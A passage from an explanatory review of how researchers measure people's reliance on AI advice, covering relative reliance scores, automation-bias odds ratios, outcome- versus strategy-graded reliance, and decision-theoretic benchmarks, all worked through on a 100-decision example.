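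The accuracy figures provide better evidence. Advice improved accuracy by 2.5 points among people who saw the highlighted words and lowered it by 1.6 among those who did not, a significant difference (p = .02). Even so, Schemmer and colleagues concluded that neither group had achieved appropriate reliance, a term they reserve for complementarity. They use the pair of relative scores to measure how close a group comes to good reliance.

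Calculating these scores for an individual requires the answer that person gave before seeing the advice, but a group average can be estimated using a separate group that worked without advice. Researchers can apply the switch-rate formula, (*A* − *m*) ÷ (1 − *m*), separately to the right and wrong predictions. In the example, agreement with right predictions rises from 72.5 to 86.25 per cent, which gives a relative AI reliance of 50 per cent. Agreement with wrong predictions rises from 40 to 55 per cent, which gives a switch rate of 25 per cent and therefore a relative self-reliance of 75 per cent. These estimates depend on the same assumptions as the original formula.

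### Technology dominance

In *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) call an AI system's influence over people's judgements dominance. Dominance is negative when the system leads people into mistakes, which is automation bias, and positive when it helps them correct their mistakes.

Cabitza and colleagues name all eight combinations of right and wrong first answers, advice and final answers. Raees and Papangelis set these names beside those from what they call the traditional view, which looks only at the advice and the final answer. The table applies both to the 100 decisions:

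| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Decisions | Traditional view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 58 | Appropriate reliance | Beneficial reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Underreliance | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 9 | Appropriate reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | Overreliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
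| Wrong | Right | Right | 11 | Appropriate reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 11 | Underreliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Overreliance | Detrimental reliance |

The relative scores use only the four middle rows, where the first answer and the advice differ. The dominance names can be confusing because "beneficial over-reliance" means correcting a mistake by following correct advice, which most researchers would not call overreliance.

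With more than two options, the table does not fully describe what happened. If the advice and a person's first and final answers are all wrong, the person may still have chosen a different option from the classifier both times. Researchers should therefore record each answer as well as whether it was right.

Cabitza and colleagues also use the four middle rows for their main scores, but express them as odds ratios. If *N* is the number of decisions:

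automation bias = [abandoned ÷ (*N* − abandoned)] ÷ [kept ÷ (*N* − kept)]

Here "abandoned" and "kept" are the numbers of right first answers that users gave up or held on to when the advice was wrong. In the example, the score is (3 ÷ 97) ÷ (9 ÷ 91), or about 0.31. A second score, detrimental algorithmic aversion, has the same form but compares wrong answers that users kept despite right advice with those they corrected. There were 11 of each in the example, so this score is 1.

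Casolin and colleagues explain that automation bias above 1 means the system draws people towards wrong answers, and algorithmic aversion below 1 means it encourages them to accept right ones. But a score of 1 does not mean that the system has no influence. Automation bias is above 1 only when people abandon more than half of the right answers that the advice contradicts, which means their relative self-reliance is below 50 per cent. The users in the example scored only 0.31, even though wrong advice led them to abandon three right answers.

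The odds ratios also depend slightly on cases where nobody disagreed. If the same 34 disagreements had occurred among 1,000 decisions instead of 100, automation bias would be 0.33 instead of 0.31, but relative self-reliance would still be 75 per cent. The percentages are easier to interpret and contain almost the same information.

In the eardrum study, automation bias was 1.2, which corresponds to a relative self-reliance of 46 per cent. Automation bias was 0.9 for doctors with at least 11 years' experience and 1.2 for those with five years or less, so the more experienced doctors were more likely to keep a correct diagnosis when the system contradicted it. Campagner and colleagues report a self-anchoring score of 6.94 for radiologists reading knee MRI scans. If this is the odds ratio for wrong answers kept and corrected, the radiologists kept a wrong answer roughly six or seven times as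 often as they replaced it with the AI's correct one. Campagner and colleagues conclude that self-anchoring undermined the AI's potential benefit for these readings.

### One name for different scores

"Overreliance" can refer to very different percentages of the same 100 decisions:

| What researchers count | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions followed | All wrong predictions | 55% |
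| Right answers abandoned | Cases where only the user was right | 25% |
| Right answers abandoned | All initial disagreements | 9% |
| Right answers abandoned | All decisions | 3% |

Spillner and colleagues used the first score in their study of university students. The second is one minus relative self-reliance. Raees and Papangelis include the third in their list of formulas, and Kokje and colleagues used the fourth in their study of face matching. Measures of "automation bias" also vary. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes measuring it by how often wrong advice overrides an initially correct judgement, which is a rate rather than an odds ratio.

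The choice of denominator can also affect comparisons between groups. Under the third definition, a group that often disagrees with correct advice has a larger denominator, so its overreliance looks lower even if it gives in to wrong advice just as often. Researchers should report the formula with the result, along with the counts in the numerator and denominator, so that readers can calculate whichever version they need.

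### Several scores for the same people

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports agreement, switching, accuracy and both relative scores for the same 249 people. Participants answered four-option logic questions, saw an AI system's answer to each and could then change their own. They did two batches of six questions, and the AI was wrong on two in each batch. After each batch, they estimated how many they had got right.

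Over both batches, participants agreed with the AI 66.5 per cent of the time, the AI was right 66.7 per cent of the time, and participants were right 56.9 per cent of the time. They must therefore have followed wrong advice in at least 9.6 per cent of decisions and overridden right advice in at least 9.8 per cent. Copying every AI answer would have raised their accuracy by almost ten points. The simplest test, which compares only the first two figures, does not detect these errors and would make their reliance look almost perfect.

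He and colleagues then compared people who had underestimated their score on the first batch with people who had estimated it correctly. The two groups had similar agreement rates (70 and 69 per cent) and switch rates (50 and 53 per cent), but the underestimators were right 72 per cent of the time and the others 61 per cent. The largest difference was in relative self-reliance, at 67 and 41 per cent, which means the underestimators were much better at keeping right answers when the AI was wrong.

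The scores diverged even more after a tutorial. Between the batches, about half of the participants worked through four questions with feedback and explanations of their mistakes. Among them were 37 people who had underestimated their first score:

| | Before the tutorial | After the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 68% | 70% |
| Switch rate | 47% | 48% |
| Relative AI reliance | 68% | 45% |
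| Relative self-reliance | 72% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 73% | 55% |

Agreement and switching did not change significantly, but the other three scores fell sharply. These people still switched in about half of their disagreements, but they accepted less of the right advice and more of the wrong advice. Someone who looked only at agreement and switching would have concluded that the tutorial had no effect on them.

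He and colleagues suggest that learning how well they had done made these people overconfident, or that seeing the AI make mistakes made them reluctant to rely on it. But chance may explain much of the fall. Someone who does unusually well on six questions is more likely to have underestimated their score, and is also likely to do less well on the next six. Among people who had overestimated their score, accuracy rose from 46 to 51 per cent. Across the whole experiment, accuracy on the second batch did not differ significantly between people who had taken the tutorial and people who had not (p = .12). The study is therefore weak evidence that the tutorial did harm, but it clearly shows that agreement can stay the same while people's decisions become much worse.

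Less reliance is not necessarily better either. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) describes a later experiment in which 234 people judged hotel reviews with a classifier's help. Some practised finding errors in the classifier's predictions and explanations, which made them rely on it less, but not more appropriately.

The relative scores use only a small share of the decisions, so a study must collect many. Each batch of logic questions contained only two wrong answers from the AI, so a person's relative self-reliance depended on two decisions at most. Someone who got both of those questions wrong at first has no score, and entering zero would make the group's average too low.

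In the 100-decision example, relative self-reliance is calculated from only 12 cases. Even if the decisions were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the estimate of 75 per cent would run from about 47 to 91 per cent. Narrowing it to about ten points on either side would require about 72 such cases, or 600 decisions in all. Researchers would need still more to allow for the similarity between decisions by the same person.

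Researchers can get more of these cases by selecting more incorrect predictions, as Schemmer and colleagues did, but this also changes the agreement rate and accuracy.

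## Judging reliance by what users could have known

The scores for following and overriding advice all depend on whether the prediction turned out to be right. Fok and Weld object that this can make a sensible decision look like a mistake. They imagine a person who has been right 60 per cent of the time and an AI system that has been right 99.999 per cent of the time on the same task. If the person is unsure, they should follow the system. But the system will be wrong about once in 100,000 cases, and a researcher who scores by outcomes will then record the decision to follow it as overreliance.

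### Outcomes and strategies

Under the usual standard, which Fok and Weld call outcome-graded reliance, reliance is appropriate when the user accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which a user should accept a recommendation when there is reason to expect the system to do better than the user on that case, and reject it otherwise.

Nobody can grade reliance by outcomes until they learn the right answer. This standard can also treat identical decisions differently. Suppose two people with the same details apply for a loan, and the system recommends lending to both. One repays and the other defaults. By this standard, a loan officer who followed both recommendations relied appropriately on the first and overrelied on the second, although nothing distinguished the two cases at the time.

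When a task has many possible answers, people can also meet the outcome-graded standard and still make poor decisions. Fok and Weld describe two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Working alone, Avery is right 80 per cent of the time and Blake 50 per cent. Their AI system is right only 10 per cent of the time, but they can always tell when it is. Both follow it in those cases and otherwise answer for themselves. Their reliance is almost perfect, yet Avery is right 82 per cent of the time and Blake 55 per cent.

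Researchers still mostly judge reliance by outcomes, as do Raees and Papangelis in their 2026 review. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues instead that any definition of appropriate reliance must account for the limited information people have when they decide.

The best strategy depends on what the user knows. Someone who knows only their own track record and the system's should always follow whichever is more accurate, and so cannot do better than that source alone. Someone who can recognise cases the system tends to get wrong can do better, as experienced photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. Knowing which kind of mistake a system makes also helps. If it rarely raises false alarms, a user can accept its positive results and concentrate on checking the negative ones.

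### Explanations that users can check

An explanation could also tell users whether a particular prediction is likely to be right. Fok and Weld argue that explanations seldom do this unless users can use them to verify the answer, as they can with a path drawn through a maze. A system may be wrong for a plausible reason, such as classifying a negative film review as positive because it opens enthusiastically, or right for a bad reason. A user who notices the bad reason might reject the right answer, and even a user who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch.

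An explanation can let users verify only part of an answer. If the path drawn through a maze crosses a wall, the user knows that the explanation is wrong but not whether the maze has another way through. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to the recommended exit does not show whether another exit is nearer. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, though they did not test this. Some outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, depend partly on things that neither the user nor the classifier has information about.

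*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment with language models that fits this argument. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people overrelied less when answers cited sources. People can check a cited source, while an explanation may only make an answer sound more convincing.

### Comparing users with an ideal decision-maker

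*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Ziyang Guo, Yifan Wu, Jason Hartline and Jessica Hullman, shows how to calculate how well people could have done. The method compares real users with an imaginary decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly.

The researcher starts with the payoff, which is the value of each answer given the truth. If every right answer earns 50 cents and a wrong one earns nothing, the best strategy is to be right as often as possible. Unequal payoffs can change the best strategy. Suppose a doctor suspects cancer and a classifier says the patient is healthy, and in such disagreements the classifier is right 90 per cent of the time. If missing a cancer is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the doctor should still override the classifier. Counting a false alarm as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.1 × 10 = 1 from following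 the classifier and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from overriding it.

The researcher then lists the signals, which are everything the decision-maker can see before choosing. These normally include the details of the case, the user's answer and the classifier's prediction. The ideal decision-maker knows how likely the user's answer and the classifier's prediction are each to be right given these signals, and picks one of them.

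Take again the 100 decisions with two options in which users alone are right 70 times and the classifier 80 times. Suppose the classifier also shows whether its confidence is high or low:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 60 | 40 |
| User right alone | 40 | 30 |
| Classifier right | 56 | 24 |
| Disagreements | 20 | 14 |
| Only the classifier right | 18 | 4 |
| Only the user right | 2 | 10 |
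| Users switch in | 10 | 4 |

The baseline is the result of always following whichever source is better overall. Here that is the classifier, with 80 right answers. The benchmark is the result of the ideal decision-maker, who follows the classifier when its confidence is high and the user when it is low. That gives 56 + 30 = 86 right answers, so using both sources well can add at most six. The real users got 78 right, eight fewer than the benchmark.

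To find out why, the researcher calculates how well the ideal decision-maker would do if it switched as often as the users did. Users switched in 14 of their 34 disagreements with the classifier. The ideal decision-maker would make all 14 switches in high-confidence cases, where the classifier is right in 90 per cent of disagreements and the user in 10 per cent. Each switch therefore adds 0.8 right answers on average, and the total is 70 + (14 × 0.8) = 81.2.

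This splits the loss of eight right answers in two:

- Reliance loss is 86 − 81.2 = 4.8. It comes from following the classifier too often or too seldom. Here users followed it too seldom, since the ideal decision-maker would have switched in 20 disagreements.
- Discrimination loss is 81.2 − 78 = 3.2. It comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. Here users made four of their switches on low-confidence cases.

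Guo and colleagues divide each loss by six, the number of right answers the ideal decision-maker gets beyond the baseline, which gives 0.8 and 0.53. These add up to more than 1 because these users did worse than the baseline.

Even the ideal decision-maker follows ten of the classifier's 20 wrong predictions and overrides four of the 80 right ones. Judged by outcomes, that is an overreliance rate of 50 per cent and an underreliance rate of 5 per cent. The real users' rates were 55 per cent for overreliance and 14 per cent for underreliance. With the information they had, they could have reduced their overreliance by only five points without losing accuracy elsewhere, even though it looks much worse than their underreliance.

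### Published experiments analysed again

The researchers applied their method to Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews. They found that the benchmark was only marginally higher than the baseline, which was the classifier's own accuracy of 87 per cent. People's own answers were close to guesses, so the ideal decision-maker had little reason to override the classifier. If the errors were independent, the classifier would have been right in about 87 per cent of disagreements. The researchers concluded that the study was poorly suited to testing complementarity because people could add almost nothing.

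The researchers also compared people who saw influential words shaded with people who learned the classifier's accuracy. Reliance loss was similar in the two groups, but discrimination loss was smaller among those who learned the accuracy. The researchers suggest that knowing the accuracy helped people recognise when the classifier was likely to do better than they would. This does not fully explain the result, because the overall accuracy is the same for every review and cannot by itself show which predictions to reject.

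The LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues gave a different result. People helped by the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but they achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. They followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected. Making them more sceptical of the AI in general, so that they followed it at the ideal rate, would have gained them very little, because nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

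In the third experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, people predicted whether offenders would be arrested again. Some answered before seeing an algorithm's prediction, and others saw it immediately. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy. The new analysis found less reliance loss among people who answered first, but slightly more discrimination loss. Answering first may therefore have brought their switch rate closer to the ideal without helping them choose when to switch. This comparison is less certain than the other two because people who saw the prediction immediately gave no initial answer, so their switch rate depends on an estimate of what they would have said.

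### What researchers need to calculate the losses

Researchers need to know the payoffs, users' own answers or a good estimate of them, and enough data to work out how often each source is right for each combination of signals. Getting enough data is difficult when every case is different, as with written reviews. If researchers treat the frequencies in such data as the true probabilities, the ideal decision-maker in effect learns the answer to every case, and is right whenever either the user or the classifier is. In the example, that would raise the benchmark from 86 to 92.

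The researchers use this figure as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they group similar cases, calculate the best choice for each group, and use separate test data to check that the groups are not too small. Their main results use the upper limit, which has the problem that Fok and Weld identified, because its ideal decision-maker has the benefit of hindsight. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with grouped cases, which makes those conclusions more convincing.

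A one-answer study with an unaided control group can still produce most of these figures. In the example, people in the control group would get about 40 of the 60 high-confidence cases and 30 of the 40 low-confidence cases right. Researchers could combine these results with the classifier's own to calculate the baseline of 80 and the benchmark of 86. They could also calculate the two losses from the switch rate, which is 41 per cent given an agreement rate of 80 per cent and a match rate of 66 per cent. These losses depend on the usual assumptions behind the switch rate. Researchers also could not use each person's own confidence as a signal, so they would miss any gain from deferring to users who are sure of themselves.

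Researchers without a control group can still compare users' final accuracy with the classifier's at each level of confidence. In the example, users are right on 48 of the 60 high-confidence cases and the classifier on 56, so users would do better to follow every high-confidence prediction. On low-confidence cases, users are right 30 times and the classifier 24, so users should not follow every low-confidence prediction. But this comparison can't show whether seeing those predictions helped them.

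### The ideal depends on the signals

Researchers have to decide which signals to count, and this can change the result considerably. These are three analyses of the same 100 decisions:

| Signals counted | Benchmark | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two answers only | 80 | 5.9 | −3.9 |
| The two answers and the classifier's confidence | 86 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Everything, with hindsight | 92 | 8.0 | 6.0 |

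If the researcher ignores confidence, the ideal decision-maker always follows the classifier, because it is right in 22 of the 34 disagreements. The benchmark then equals the baseline, so the difference between them is zero and the losses can't be divided by it. When the difference is very small, as in the hotel study, dividing by it can make the losses very large. Reporting losses in percentage points as well is safer.

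The negative discrimination loss means that users chose when to switch better than anyone could have by seeing only the two answers. They must have used something the researcher left out, whether the classifier's confidence or the details of the case.

A benchmark can also assume that users could have known too much. Everything needed to answer an LSAT question is in the question, so a perfect reasoner would never need an AI system's advice. A benchmark that assumes perfect reading of the question partly measures how hard the question is, as well as how badly people used the advice. Researchers should therefore favour signals that users could realistically have acted on, such as the displayed confidence or the type of case, and check whether their conclusions change with a different set of signals.

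### Whether users could have found the best choice

The ideal decision-maker knows how often each source is right, but real users often do not. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that a study can blame poor results on biased judgement only if participants had enough information to work out the best choice. They examined 46 studies of decisions made with AI, and 39 of these drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

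They illustrate the problem with an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights that may be delayed. Participants learn that the model is 80 per cent accurate and see its confidence in each prediction, but they do not learn how common delays are or whether the confidence figure takes account of what the model predicted. If explanations then make people follow more wrong predictions, the researcher cannot call this a bias, because even a perfectly rational person could not have worked out the best choice. Similarly, people in the hotel study who saw only the label did not know that the classifier was right 87 per cent of the time, so their failure to follow it more often does not show that they reasoned badly.

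Hullman and colleagues divide the possible causes of a loss more finely. Participants may start with wrong beliefs about how common each outcome is, misread the display, fail to revise their beliefs correctly, or choose badly given what they believe. Telling these causes apart usually requires extra questions, such as how likely participants think the classifier is to be right. Researchers should also score answers by the same rule they use for payment, or they may penalise people for doing what they were paid to do.

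Users may also follow a less accurate classifier because thinking takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a fully informed, rational person should accept a prediction without working on the case when:

classifier's chance of being right ≥ user's chance − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

Suppose a right answer earns five cents, a wrong one loses five, and users would pay one cent to avoid the effort of deciding for themselves. They should follow the classifier even if it is up to ten percentage points less accurate than they are. An ideal decision-maker whose payoff includes only accuracy would treat following the less accurate classifier as a loss. Researchers can add effort to the payoff, but the value of avoiding it is hard to measure and varies from person to person.

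Holstein and colleagues tested the idea with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify 30 distorted images. For each image, they could accept the AI's answer or solve it themselves. Those who earned six pence for any right answer accepted the AI's answer about 51 per cent of the time. Others earned three pence, plus a bonus of six pence for solving images on which the AI was not confident, and accepted its answer only about 20 per cent of the time. Payment clearly affected reliance, though its effect on accuracy is much less certain. The researchers report the rise in accuracy from 64.3 to 65.3 per cent as significant, but a difference that small (0.09 standard deviations) would normally be well within what chance could produce with 60 people per group.

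A third group could earn a three-pence bonus on any image. Its members often chose to solve an image themselves and then gave the AI's answer, and some admitted doing so just for the bonus. Counting only how often people chose to accept the AI's answer would therefore have overstated their independence.

### Research since the framework

The framework does not explain why people combine their own judgement badly with advice. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study one possible reason, that people may treat advice as independent when it uses evidence they have already seen. Suppose a doctor and a classifier both base their view on the same blood test, which gives a 70 per cent chance that the patient is ill. If the doctor counts the classifier's view as separate evidence of the same strength, they will think the chance is about 84 per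 cent, although they have learned nothing new.

In this model, advice helps only if the value of its new information exceeds the harm from misusing it. When people and the classifier share a moderate amount of evidence, a weak classifier makes people's decisions worse and a strong one improves them. When they share most of their evidence, showing people the advice is never the best option. People should decide alone while the classifier is weak, and the classifier should decide alone once it is strong enough. These mathematical results assume that people always ignore the overlap in evidence, so they show how advice can do harm but not how often it does.

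Berger and colleagues separate the same two failures without defining an ideal decision-maker. They use signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise. In their analysis, *d*′ measures how well people distinguish right advice from wrong, and *c* measures how reluctant they are to take any advice. A *d*′ of zero means people cannot tell right advice from wrong, and a *c* of zero means they lean neither towards taking advice nor against it. The average switch rates in their ten datasets, 34 per cent for right advice and 20 per cent for wrong advice, give a *d*′ of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63, so people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and also took too little advice.

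In the hotel study, simply taking more advice would have helped considerably, but for book reviews, where people and the AI were both accurate, people would have needed to become much better at recognising wrong advice. Researchers can calculate these measures without listing signals, but the measures still depend on outcomes, so a low *d*′ could mean either that users missed useful signals or that there were none.

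In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend the original framework by measuring how much useful information a set of answers contains. They calculate how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from seeing the answers, compared with knowing only how common each outcome is. In an earlier experiment on detecting deepfakes (videos faked with AI), the classifier's predictions contained about 65 per cent of the total available value. People's own judgements contained about 15 per cent, and their judgements after seeing the predictions contained about 30 per cent. People therefore used some of the information in the predictions but lost more than half of its value.

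The researchers also asked 421 people to estimate house prices before and after seeing a model's prediction. They compared two models with almost the same accuracy. One used two features that had been disguised so that people could not interpret them. That model offered more new information and reduced people's errors slightly more (by 6.24 percentage points, against 5.96). The gap was wider when explanations highlighted where the model added to what people already knew (6.94 against 5.31). The researchers designed the models to differ in this way, so the benefit may be smaller in practice.

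The benchmark measures how much better people could have done with the available information. Guo and colleagues answer the objection that real people do not calculate probabilities like an ideal decision-maker by pointing out that the benchmark does not assume they do. A gap between people's performance and the benchmark may be a reason to change the display, the training or the payment instead of blaming the user.
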